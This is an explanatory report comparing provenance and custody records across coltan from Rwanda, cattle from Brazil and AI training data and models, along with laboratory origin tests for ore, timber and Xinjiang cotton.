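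Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, according to customs data. Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought coltan from Rubaya, relying mainly on traders who said they had sold it to the companies. When a researcher posed as a trader selling Rubaya coltan, two exporters offered to buy it and help get it across the border. Most of the five did not reply to the allegations. Miningmx reports that Eddy Habimana, who runs one of them, Boss Mining Solution, told Reuters that everything the company buys complies with international guidelines.

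Most of the witnesses are anonymous smugglers whose accounts readers can't check. But they describe the same practice from different positions in the trade, and the UN experts had already traced the ore as far as Rwanda. The evidence that smuggled ore got tags is strong, though it is less certain how much of it did.

### What ITSCI's figures show

ITSCI (2026) objects that the investigation treated a whole country's trade as suspect without identifying a single shipment that financed conflict. It also disputes the smuggler's story of unlimited tags, saying it distributes tags every two weeks in quantities that depend on what each mine could plausibly produce. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible output or misused tags, and classed 44 of them as high risk.

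Its best evidence is the trade figures. If the additional minerals smuggled in 2025 had carried ITSCI tags, the exports ITSCI recorded should have risen. Instead they fell, while Rwanda's official exports of the three minerals rose by a third. The 2024 figures below are calculated from the 2025 totals and the changes that ITSCI published.

| Exports from Rwanda (tonnes) | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
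| Tin, tantalum and tungsten minerals recorded by ITSCI | 7,463 | 6,646 | −11% |
| Official exports of the same minerals | 9,987 | 13,295 | +33% |
| Coltan recorded by ITSCI | 2,354 | 2,038 | −13% |
| Coltan that other countries reported importing from Rwanda | 2,909 | 3,264 | +12% |

About half of Rwanda's official trade in the three minerals therefore took place outside ITSCI in 2025. For coltan alone, the gap between other countries' imports and ITSCI's records grew from 555 tonnes to 1,226 tonnes. ITSCI argues that nobody can explain the increase by looking only at its members, and on these figures it is right.

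The reply is weaker for 2024, the year M23 captured Rubaya, because according to Global Witness, ITSCI's tags then covered almost all of Rwanda's official coltan exports. ITSCI points out that its tagged coltan grew by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Eight months of smuggling at the UN's rate would have brought in 960 tonnes. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so much of the new ore could have replaced ore that traders had smuggled and tagged earlier.

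Totals can't settle this, because a falling total can still include smuggled ore, but they can set some limits. Rwanda's development board has declared annual production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the three minerals, but official exports reached 13,295 tonnes in 2025. Stockpiles or legally imported ore might account for part of the difference. UN experts have found even the declared production hard to reconcile with other data, including ITSCI's records.

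ITSCI has also acted against its own members. It has suspended six local exporters, some of which the UN experts named, and stopped giving tags to several mining companies that used more than one tagging service. ITSCI says these steps contributed to the fall in its 2025 figures. According to Global Witness, ITSCI later reinstated two exporters, one within days.

The two organisations also disagree about what buyers should do. Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they check its origin and grade directly before export. ITSCI replies that Rwanda does mine coltan, and that a boycott would hurt miners who have nothing to do with M23. It prefers to suspend particular companies and areas, as it did in Masisi.

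ITSCI stresses that it does not certify minerals as conflict-free and that buyers remain responsible for their own due diligence. A tag is evidence that someone entered a bag in the system under a mine's name, but it doesn't prove that the ore came from that mine. A phone maker needs other evidence to truthfully claim that it did.

### Exporters with a choice of scheme

An exporter that ITSCI suspends can look for tags from another scheme. The main alternative in Rwanda is Better Mining, which belongs to the consultancy SLR. According to Global Witness, ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and Better Mining began working with it the same month. Another exporter, Space Mining, had been with Better Mining for about seven months when ITSCI suspended it in October 2025. Traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to both companies while the companies were working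 with Better Mining.

Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting coltan after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At the same time, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. The two companies gave the same address in their corporate documents. Better Off started working with Better Mining that month. Neither company replied to Global Witness.

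Better Mining denies that it tagged coltan from the conflict. It told Global Witness that it screens companies before they join, monitors them in the field, controls its tags and has outside auditors. It also said it had not yet decided whether to admit Sunrise itself. Outsiders find these claims hard to assess because Better Mining does not publish its members' names or the risks it identifies. ITSCI publishes both, which made it easier to investigate and may explain why it feels singled out.

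Competition between tagging schemes weakens a suspension because the exporter can threaten to leave. It also undermines the check on output, as declaring one cocoa farm to two importers does. If a mine produces 10 tonnes a month and two schemes each allow it tags for 10, the owner can use the extra tags on smuggled ore. ITSCI therefore withheld tags from companies that used several services.

A monopoly isn't an obvious solution. ITSCI published three incident reports about SMB, on events more than two months old, the day after the company announced it was leaving. Global Witness considers this an abuse of the reporting system and says it scared off buyers and left 120 tonnes of SMB's minerals unsold. ITSCI has denied using unfair means against its competitor. Global Witness thinks a second scheme could raise standards, provided it doesn't accept companies that the first has suspended for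 good reason.

Schemes could keep competing if they shared their data. A study published by BMZ, the German development ministry, recommends shared identifiers and data formats so that information can move between systems. With one identifier per mine, the second scheme would see that the first had already issued tags for all 10 tonnes. A common list of suspended companies and their owners would help with cases like Sunrise. But ITSCI reports that the Responsible Minerals Initiative is ending the programme under which it assessed and recognised some of these schemes, so there will be even less common oversight.

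Better coordination would not remove the temptation to evade or subvert the formal trade. The Responsible Minerals Initiative acknowledged in *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) that Rubaya's large output and its widely known illegality create "serious incentives" to do so.

### Cattle that change ranches

Brazil's cattle trade has a similar problem even though its official records are unusually detailed. A rancher who moves cattle needs a transit permit (GTA, its Portuguese initials), which lists the number, age and sex of the animals, the purpose of the journey, and the ranches at each end. State agencies introduced these permits to control disease, so each permit covers a batch rather than identifying individual animals. A separate land registry, the CAR, records the property boundaries that owners declare.

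In 2009, under pressure from Greenpeace and federal prosecutors, Brazil's largest meatpackers began signing agreements not to buy cattle from recently deforested land. To check a seller, a slaughterhouse finds the ranch in the registry, lays its boundary over a deforestation map, and rejects the seller if any of the ranch has been illegally cleared.

But the average animal lives on three ranches. A calf might be born on newly cleared land, grow up on a second ranch and fatten on a third. The slaughterhouse gets the permit for the last journey and the registration of the last ranch. The earlier permits cover sales between ranchers, who don't have to show them to the slaughterhouse. Although the agreements also cover indirect suppliers, for over a decade the companies checked only the ranches that sold directly to them.

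Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues, in *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation*, measured the gap by joining the two databases. They downloaded more than four million permit records from 2013 to 2018 for the Amazon states of Mato Grosso and Pará, then matched ranches and owners to the property maps. The matching was difficult because most permits don't carry the property's registry number and owners' names are often misspelled. They matched about 94,600 ranches, and 88% of them supplied companies with agreements, directly or through one other ranch.

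| Type of land | Deforestation, 2009–2017 (hectares) | Share of total | Did slaughterhouses monitor it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct suppliers' ranches named on permits | 176,512 | 19% | Yes |
| Direct suppliers' other properties | 204,670 | 22% | No |
| Indirect suppliers' ranches named on permits | 315,222 | 34% | No |
| Indirect suppliers' other properties | 224,556 | 24% | No |

Slaughterhouses thus monitored land that accounted for only 19% of the deforestation connected to their suppliers. The "other properties" belong to the same owners in the same municipality but do not appear on permits. A rancher with one clean property and one deforested property can raise cattle on both and list only the clean one on permits. The researchers could not confirm that cattle had lived on all of this land, so the figures show where laundering was possible, not how much took place. But they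 could map only 38% of indirect suppliers, compared with 64% of direct ones, so they probably undercounted deforestation among indirect suppliers.

Gibbs and colleagues also found that 80% of the cattle slaughtered by these companies had a link to deforestation. That figure includes animals that may never have lived on a deforested ranch. If one of a rancher's five suppliers has cleared forest, the study counts every animal the rancher sells, because the permits can't show which ones came from that supplier.

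According to the study, direct suppliers with deforestation on their own ranches sold about 3.8 million cattle for slaughter, and indirect suppliers with deforestation sold about 3.6 million to otherwise clean ranches. If all of those cattle were slaughtered, they would make up about 27% of the total. The true share could be higher, since this rough estimate leaves out ranches farther back in the supply chain and owners' other properties.

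The slaughterhouse is buying from a mixed supply, and 80% of its cattle fail the segregation standard. Ranchers could still sell most of those animals as clean under the mass balance standard.

### Cattle from Apyterewa

In 2024 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, used the same permits to trace cattle out of Pará's Apyterewa Indigenous Territory, where commercial ranching is illegal. Federal prosecutors had identified 86 ranches inside the territory and found that none had sold directly to a slaughterhouse after 2019. EIA found 217 permits, issued between 2020 and early 2023, for 11,757 cattle that left 58 of these ranches for properties outside the territory.

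Just over half of the animals, 6,142, went to 43 ranches that sold to JBS, the world's largest meat producer. Only 17% of all the cattle leaving those ranches went to JBS, so JBS did not necessarily buy all 6,142. Some of the ranches sold mainly to JBS or to another meatpacker, Frigol, which makes it more likely that those companies received cattle from the territory.

One ranch next to the territory, Vaca Baia II, had about 50 hectares of pasture. Under the companies' monitoring protocol, selling more than three cattle per hectare a year is suspicious unless the ranch has facilities for keeping cattle more densely. By that standard, the ranch should have sold at most 150 a year, or about 490 between January 2020 and March 2023. According to permits, it sent out 2,958, 57% of them to JBS. The roughly 1,700 that JBS received were more than three times the limit, so JBS could have detected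 the problem from its own purchases alone.

Another ranch had at most 47 hectares available for production, yet sold more than 18,000 cattle to JBS and Frigol. Frigol told EIA that the owner had declared it a feedlot, where cattle live close together on bought feed, and supplied photographs. EIA found no sign of a feedlot in satellite images. JBS said it had blocked both ranches and that its earlier purchases had followed the protocol. Frigol argued that only a compulsory national system for tracing individual animals would solve the wider problem.

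JBS and Frigol had promised to monitor their suppliers' suppliers by 2025. That would still miss many animals, since about a third of the cattle leaving the intermediary ranches went to another ranch. Pará's government pledged in 2023 to trace every animal in the state by 2026, and the federal government later announced a national system with a much longer timetable. Ear tags would help most if ranchers had to attach them at birth, because a calf first tagged on its second ranch will look as if it was born there.

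### Where the record begins

In both the coltan and cattle trades, the buyer's record began after the illicit goods had entered the supply chain. A bag of Rubaya coltan got its first tag in Rwanda, and the permit that reached the slaughterhouse listed the last ranch as the animal's origin. Even if everyone who handled the goods after that kept perfect records, comparing those records would not reveal the illicit source, because they would all repeat the same false or incomplete origin.

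Brazil's gap looks easier to close than the one at Rubaya. The state agency had issued permits for cattle leaving Apyterewa, so evidence of the first journey existed, but the slaughterhouses did not use it. At Rubaya, M23 controls the mines, and ITSCI could not keep tagging there without helping M23 sell its coltan. An accurate record has to start at the mine, but the presence of an armed group keeps inspectors away.

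When inspectors can't reach the source, they can look for sellers who supply more than they could have produced. This comparison exposed the seven mines at Nzibira, whose tagged ore came to about five times their estimated output, and Vaca Baia II, which supplied about six times its limit in cattle. Both ITSCI and the meatpackers already had rules about plausible output. The rules would have worked better if agents had refused tags, and slaughterhouses had refused cattle, once a supplier reached its limit. Amounts too small to push a supplier over its limit would still get through, as they do with cocoa. A laboratory test of the ore could catch some of these, but according to Global Witness, Rwanda has refused to use one developed for this purpose.

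An AI developer that logs every file from the moment of download has the same gap in its records. If a pirated novel arrives inside a public dataset, the log will correctly record the dataset's name, the date and the size of the file. To find out how the novel got there, an investigator would need records from whoever compiled the dataset.

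## Custody records for training data and models

A public dataset usually comes with a description page and a licence label. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, the uploader writes both and can easily post a false label. A developer that copies the label into its own log records the uploader's claim, but not where the text came from.

### Labels, ingredient lists and signatures

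A developer that fine-tuned an existing model can name the original in a tag on the new model's page or in a configuration file. Some developers fill in only one, so *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searched both.

Whether a model has a parent also depends on how derivation is defined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights. A distilled model takes only the outputs, so it has no parent under that definition. Its developer may also prefer not to disclose which model it was distilled from. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes three AI laboratories that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract a leading model's abilities.

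Photographs, videos and documents can have content credentials, which follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a signed note that records which device or program made the file and how people edited it. It includes a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so nobody can attach the credential to another picture unnoticed. But screenshots and text scraped from web pages have no credentials. Since most legitimate files never had one, a missing credential is not evidence of wrongdoing.

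A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI, including its author's name and signature, a hash of the model, and the earlier models that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. The guidance is voluntary, and the list's author can be someone other than the model's producer. The signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can sign a list that leaves out a source.

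Developers can also sign the model itself. The signing format from OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, lists every file with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. Buyers often don't benefit, because checking signatures at download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

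| Record | Who writes it | What ties it to the data or model | If someone omits or removes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset page and licence label | The uploader | The dataset's name | The files still download and work |
| Declared parent | The developer of the new model | The model's name | The model looks as if its developer trained it from scratch |
| Content credential | A camera, editing program or AI tool | A hash of one version of the file | The file still opens, without its history |
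| Bill of materials | The developer or a third party | The model's name, ideally with a hash | The model still runs |
| Model signature | The publisher | A hash of every file | An unsigned copy runs just as well |

A bag of Rwandan ore is hard to sell legally without a tag. Most AI records aren't needed in this way, because a user can download and run a model that has none of them.

Signatures also stop working when someone changes the files for an innocent reason. Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to make the files smaller. Rounding changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer matches. A suspicious user could repeat the rounding on the signed original and compare the results. But Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular repositories of quantised models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* and found that none had recorded enough detail for this.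 They then tried it on four repositories and, after working out two missing settings, reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem by recording a few more settings.

### How often the records are missing or wrong

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), the first large audit of dataset licences, covered 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. According to a summary in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that many datasets had no explicit licence and that a hosting site had labelled others more permissively than their creators intended.

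A later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), followed licences downstream across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive terms and used a permissive licence.

Even permissive licences have conditions, such as including the licence text and the copyright notice. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, about 96% of the datasets and models with permissive labels lacked the licence text. The permission is in that text, so without it a user can't be sure what the label allows.

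*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence, which by default means the author has reserved all rights. When the dataset had no licence, the model made from it still had one 88.8% of the time. Share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts a work to keep the same licence, reached the application in only 4.7% of cases.

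Those figures overstate the wrongdoing if training is lawful without a licence, as some US courts have held. A developer that relies on fair use may not have to pass on a dataset's terms. The chains include only models whose developers declared their data, and Jewitt and colleagues can't tell whether the others are better or worse.

Only about 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face list their training datasets, according to the *Permissive-Washing* audit. The share is higher among popular models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and 39% listed datasets. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this score measures only how many fields have an entry, so a false entry counts as much as a true one. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research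 on 1.82 million models, 96% of which had at least one important field missing or wrong.

The Books3 dataset circulated under the permissive MIT licence even though its compiler had taken its 196,640 books from a pirate library. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues list Claude and Llama among the models trained on it. In a later case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The developer's liability depended on how it got the books, which a custody record should show.

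Missing licences have something like a choke point, since the top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquires a licence that its data never had. ImageNet-1K, a collection of images, alone supplies data to 243 models. Settling the rights to a few dozen such datasets would help more than asking every small developer for better paperwork.

### Records made during training

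A developer can keep stronger records if it starts before training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed saving the model's weights at regular points, called checkpoints, together with the data and settings for each stretch in between. A verifier picks some stretches, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't expect an exact match, because tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic add up and two runs of the same training give different weights. A mismatched hash therefore "proves nothing", as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) puts it.

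That scheme was meant to settle who owns a model, so it only had to defeat cheats who spent less on computing than the real developer. A developer hiding its data might be willing to spend more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore designed a stricter version, with these steps:

1. The developer hashes every item of data, then hashes all those hashes together with a short random number *r*. For items *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, this gives a seed *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*), where *H* is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end.
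2. A public program uses the seed to choose the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
4. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed, tests each checkpoint for signs of the data declared just before it, and repeats any stretch that looks suspicious.

Changing one letter in one item changes the seed and therefore the order of the whole dataset. A developer thus has practically no way to find a second, innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.

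The test in step 5 uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on *d*.

This figure jumps just after the model trains on *d* and then slowly falls. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the jump will be missing. Sampling 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% of the computing used in the original run, before any stretches are repeated. Choi and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

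Undeclared data is harder to catch. The verifier can't test for a text it doesn't know about, so the loss test can't detect additions. Repeating the training can reveal them, because the extra data changes the weights. In one experiment, researchers added computer code equal to 5% of the data in a single stretch of training. When they retrained that stretch on the declared data alone, the result visibly differed from the original.

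The verifier still has to pick the right stretch of training to repeat. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer added pirated text to ten. Repeating 20 at random would give the verifier an 18% chance of hitting at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat about 258, or roughly a quarter of the run. Large additions can cause a spike in how far the weights moved, which shows the verifier where to look, but Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of data added to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations.

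It also requires the developer to choose all the training data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. And the verifier sees everything, including the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating the training in a data centre that both sides trust, but the two sides would first have to agree on which data centre to use.

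### Attested chips and zero-knowledge proofs

With attestation, the hardware produces the record. A chip with a secure mode hashes the software it loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. That signature alone identifies the program but not the data. If the program also hashes each file it reads and the weights it produces, the chip's signature can cover the whole record. Erfan and colleagues mention a system called AICert that combines training settings, dataset hashes and outputs in this way.

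*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from running a model in a secure mode at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Training is more demanding than running a model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that training entirely inside the secure mode is often impractical on older equipment, where only the main processor has one. The verifier must also trust the chipmaker's design and the cloud company that guards the machines against physical tampering.

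A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of hash, to its data and weights, then proves mathematically that each training step followed from them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights, but producing it is slow. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved fine-tuning steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step for a system that also ties the proof to records of the data's origin. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

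Nobody can yet prove a large model's full training this way. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Even if proving took only a thousand times as long as training, proving an 11-day run on 16,000 chips would occupy those chips for about 30 years. Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, which is how well the finished model predicts texts that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. They warn against treating this as proof of the model's provenance.

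A fine-tuning proof takes the original model as given, so it does not cover the data used to train that model. Neither a proof nor an attested chip can show whether a file was pirated, so a developer who commits to Books3 under its MIT label will pass every check.

### Why nobody can weigh a dataset

Weighing exposed the mines at Nzibira, where far more ore was tagged than the mines produced. The argument that such mass balance checks can't work for data is that a developer still has all of a dataset after training on it, whereas a trader who sells a tonne of certified cocoa no longer has it to sell. Comparing the amounts of data bought and used therefore won't reveal that the developer also trained on something it did not declare.

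The premise about cocoa is true, but scarcity doesn't have to be physical. Under book and claim, a certificate is an entry in a register, which cancels it after one use. Publishers could sell numbered licences for their data in the same way, each good for one training run. This would stop a developer from using one licence for ten models, but not from training on a pirated copy, which would work without a licence.

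Data can be copied, which helps auditors as well as cheats. A developer can give an auditor a complete copy of its training data without losing its own, and the auditor can search that copy ten years later, whereas cocoa can't be tested after people have eaten it.

The conclusion is where compute matters. Copying a file uses up nothing, but training on it uses chip time. By the estimate *C* ≈ 6*ND*, a model with *N* parameters and a measured compute of *C* can't have processed more than

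*D* = *C* ÷ 6*N*

tokens, or 15 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. If the developer declared 15 trillion and the measurement is exact, it had no chip time left for more.

So an inspector can limit the total, but only loosely. A 5% measurement error would leave room for another 750 billion tokens. At an assumed 130,000 tokens a book, all of Books3 comes to about 26 billion tokens, so it would fit nearly 30 times over. Training on a single novel would take one chip a little over two minutes. Even with a perfect measurement, the inspector would miss a developer replacing some of the declared text with the same amount of pirated text.

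To catch a swap, the verifier needs a record that connects the weights to particular data, such as the one Choi and colleagues designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that compute accounting supports this record, because a developer needs computing power to forge a convincing set of checkpoints and may not have enough to spare if inspectors have counted its chips.

The argument is therefore right that counting can't detect pirated text, because copying leaves no stock missing, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of check. Enough pirated text changes a model's weights, and repeating the training can expose that. Neither counting nor repeating the training is sensitive enough to detect one book among millions.

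### A novel sold as synthetic data

Suppose a novelist posts a novel on her website under a licence that forbids commercial use. A scraper copies it into a public dataset and labels the whole dataset as MIT-licensed. A data company downloads the dataset, has a language model paraphrase every chapter, and sells the result as synthetic fiction. An AI developer buys that fiction in good faith and keeps every record described above.

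| Step | What the records correctly show afterwards | Where the trail breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scraper copies and relabels the novel | The dataset's name and uploader | The licence notice and any content credential stay on the website |
| The data company paraphrases it | The company produced this text with a language model | The wording and the hash are new, so neither matches the novel |
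| The developer lists its sources | It bought synthetic fiction from this company | The bill of materials has no entry for the scraped dataset |
| The developer trains the model | These weights came from these files | The training proof starts with the paraphrase |
| The developer signs and publishes the model | This developer released these files | The signature covers the model's files, not the history of its data |
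| A user quantises the model and reposts it | The user's name and, if the user fills in the tag, the parent model | The developer's signature no longer matches |

Only the scraper's label is false. The developer's summary under the EU AI Act could also be accurate, because it doesn't have to name the texts that synthetic data was derived from.

The data company could have kept each paraphrase traceable by storing it with a hash of the original chapter and the name of the dataset the chapter came from. An attested chip could confirm that the company produced the paraphrase from that chapter. Buyers would have to insist on these records, since a seller of synthetic data gains little from disclosing that the data began as someone else's novel. If they did, the novelist could search the scraped dataset, which still contains her sentences word for word.

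## Testing goods for their origin

A false entry at the start of a custody record can go undetected in every later check of the papers. An origin test examines the goods instead. A laboratory measures something in the cotton, wood or ore that depends on where it came from, and compares the result with those from samples of known origin.

### Signals from rain, soil and rock

Isotopes are versions of an element with different weights. A few hydrogen atoms in rainwater are about twice as heavy as the rest, and their share varies with latitude and distance from the sea. Cotton plants and birch trees build their tissue partly from that water, so the share of heavy hydrogen in the fibre and wood varies in a similar way. The isotopes used in these tests are stable, so they don't decay as the product ages. Plants also take up small amounts of metals and other trace elements from the soil.

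DNA can show the genus of a piece of wood and sometimes the species. If trees in different regions have developed genetic differences, it can also suggest where the wood grew. DNA doesn't help much in finding the origin when farmers plant the same variety in several countries.

| Test | What the laboratory measures | What it can suggest | What weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable isotopes | Ratios of heavy to light atoms | The climate and water where a plant grew | Blending; places with similar climates |
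| Trace elements | Small amounts of metals and other elements | The soil where a plant grew | Differences within one forest or tree |
| DNA | Genetic markers | The species, and sometimes the region | Damage in processing; varieties planted widely |
| Ore fingerprint | Elements in individual grains of ore | The deposit | Mixing before export; smelting |

### From a bag of tin ore to a verdict

The German geological survey, BGR, has been developing an "analytical fingerprint" for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores since 2006. Gäbler, Rehder and colleagues (2013), in *Cassiterite fingerprinting by LA-ICP-MS*, describe a version for cassiterite, the main ore of tin. It works as follows:

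1. Geologists collect reference samples from known mines. The database had 185, of which 110 came from Central Africa.
2. The laboratory sets grains from the suspect bag in resin, polishes them and picks out the cassiterite. The amount of other rock in the bag depends on how well the miner cleaned the ore, so it is a poor clue to origin.
3. A laser vaporises a thin line on each of 40 to 50 grains, and an instrument measures the elements in the vapour.
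4. For each of ten elements, including uranium and tungsten, the analyst uses a statistical test (the Wilcoxon rank-sum test) to compare the bag with every reference sample. The test gives a p-value, which is very small if two samples from one source would rarely differ so much.
5. The analyst counts the elements with a p-value below 0.00001. The reference sample with the fewest such mismatches ranks first.
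6. If the sample from the mine named in the papers ranks lower than tenth, the analyst treats the claimed origin as doubtful.

The analyst has to compare the whole spread of values, because concentrations in grains from a single bag can differ a hundredfold. Gäbler and colleagues measured the difference between two spreads with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

*D* = the largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|,

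where *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of grains in each sample with a concentration of at most *x*. If 80% of the grains in one sample and 30% in the other have no more than 2 milligrams of uranium per kilogram, *D* is at least 0.5.

The method used these distances to judge 69 pairs of samples from the same location and 834 pairs from different locations. In repeated trials, it misjudged 4.3% of the same-location pairs and 7.1% of the different-location pairs. A 4.3% error rate would put about 43 of every 1,000 correctly labeled bags under suspicion.

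The ranking method had better reported results. For all 43 samples that had a partner from the same location, that partner ranked in the top ten of about 180. But Gäbler and colleagues chose the cut-off using those same samples, so this was not an independent test. Ten reference samples always fall within the cut-off, wherever the tested ore came from, so a smuggler who named a mine at random would pass about one time in 18. One who knew which mines had similar ore could pass more often.

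Setting the cut-off is partly a choice about whom to protect. In *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020) tried two cut-offs on seven samples of tin ore from one deposit. The stricter one wrongly rejected half of the comparisons with one of the samples. The looser one rejected none, but a looser cut-off also makes it easier for ore from elsewhere to pass.

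### Checking a claim or identifying a source

The ore fingerprint tests only whether a bag could have come from the mine named in its papers. In *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024) call this verification, and they use determination for cases where a laboratory works out an unknown origin.

Verifying a claimed origin is easier than identifying an unknown one because the laboratory mainly needs good samples from the claimed place. If a trader says that some birch is Latvian, a laboratory with enough Latvian birch samples can reject the claim without any Russian ones. To show that the wood is Russian, it would need samples from Russia and from everywhere else the tree might have grown.

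Mortier and colleagues built tests of both kinds from 929 trees in Eastern Europe. For each point *x* on a map, their model predicts the average *μⱼ*(*x*) and variance *σⱼ*²(*x*) of each isotope or trace-element measurement *j*. If the suspect wood has measurements *yⱼ*, its mismatch with that point is

*S*(*x*) = the sum over all *j* of (*yⱼ* − *μⱼ*(*x*))² ÷ *σⱼ*²(*x*).

The test rejects a claimed country only if the mismatch is too large at every point in that country, so a false claim is easier to disprove when it names a smaller area. In simulations with birch, the test rejected 40% of false claims about a country, 52% about a region and 60% about a block a quarter of a degree on each side. For Russian birch, the rate rose from 59% for countries to 82% for blocks. The test was designed to accept about 95% of true claims.

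The EUDR's plot coordinates should therefore make origin tests more useful. But the test's resolution of a quarter of a degree is about 28 km from north to south. It would be unlikely to catch a cocoa trader who falsely gives the coordinates of the farm next door, since both farms get the same rain. Even some countries were hard to tell apart, such as when the model had to detect Ukrainian birch sold as Romanian.

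Identifying an unknown origin was much less precise. The model's best estimate was off by 180 to 230 km on average, depending on the kind of tree. For birch, the area of 95% confidence covered about 333,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Finland. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, says, however, that scientists can place wood within a few kilometres by combining isotopes with genetic mapping. That may be possible where reference samples are dense, but the Eastern European results give no reason to expect it in general.

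The burden of proof affects which kind of test an official needs. If an importer tells US customs that its cotton grew in Texas, a test that rules out Texas removes the importer's main argument, even if nobody can say where the cotton grew. But a prosecutor who accuses a plywood importer of breaking sanctions has to show that the wood came from a banned country.

### Xinjiang cotton in the shops

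Journalists can test clothes without anyone's permission because they can buy them. Twice in 2022, Bloomberg had a laboratory test garments that Shein, an online retailer, had shipped to the United States. *Shein's Cotton Tied to Chinese Region Accused of Forced Labor* (Prasso, 2022) reports that the laboratory found Xinjiang cotton both times.

A larger survey covered 822 products from retailers in the United States and other countries between February 2023 and March 2024. According to Applied DNA Sciences' *Tests highlight Xinjiang cotton concerns*, 19% contained Xinjiang cotton. Just Style reports that 57% of the positive samples were described as containing American cotton.

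The two companies behind the survey, Applied DNA Sciences and the isotope-testing firm Stratum Reservoir, sell such tests. They also declined to name the retailers, according to The Japan Times (2024), so outsiders can't repeat the work on the same brands. Error alone probably doesn't explain the result, since a test that wrongly flagged 5% of clean products would have produced only about 41 positives. But some of the products were on sale outside the United States, so the 19% is not an estimate of the share of cotton entering the country that is illegal.

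US customs ran 86 tests on clothes and shoes collected between December 2022 and May 2023. Thirteen results, or 15%, were consistent with Xinjiang cotton, BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. According to Just Style, ten of the 13 came from one group of 37 garments, leaving only three among the other 49. The agency did not explain how it had chosen the garments, according to The Financial Express. If officers picked the most suspicious ones, the share in ordinary imports would be lower.

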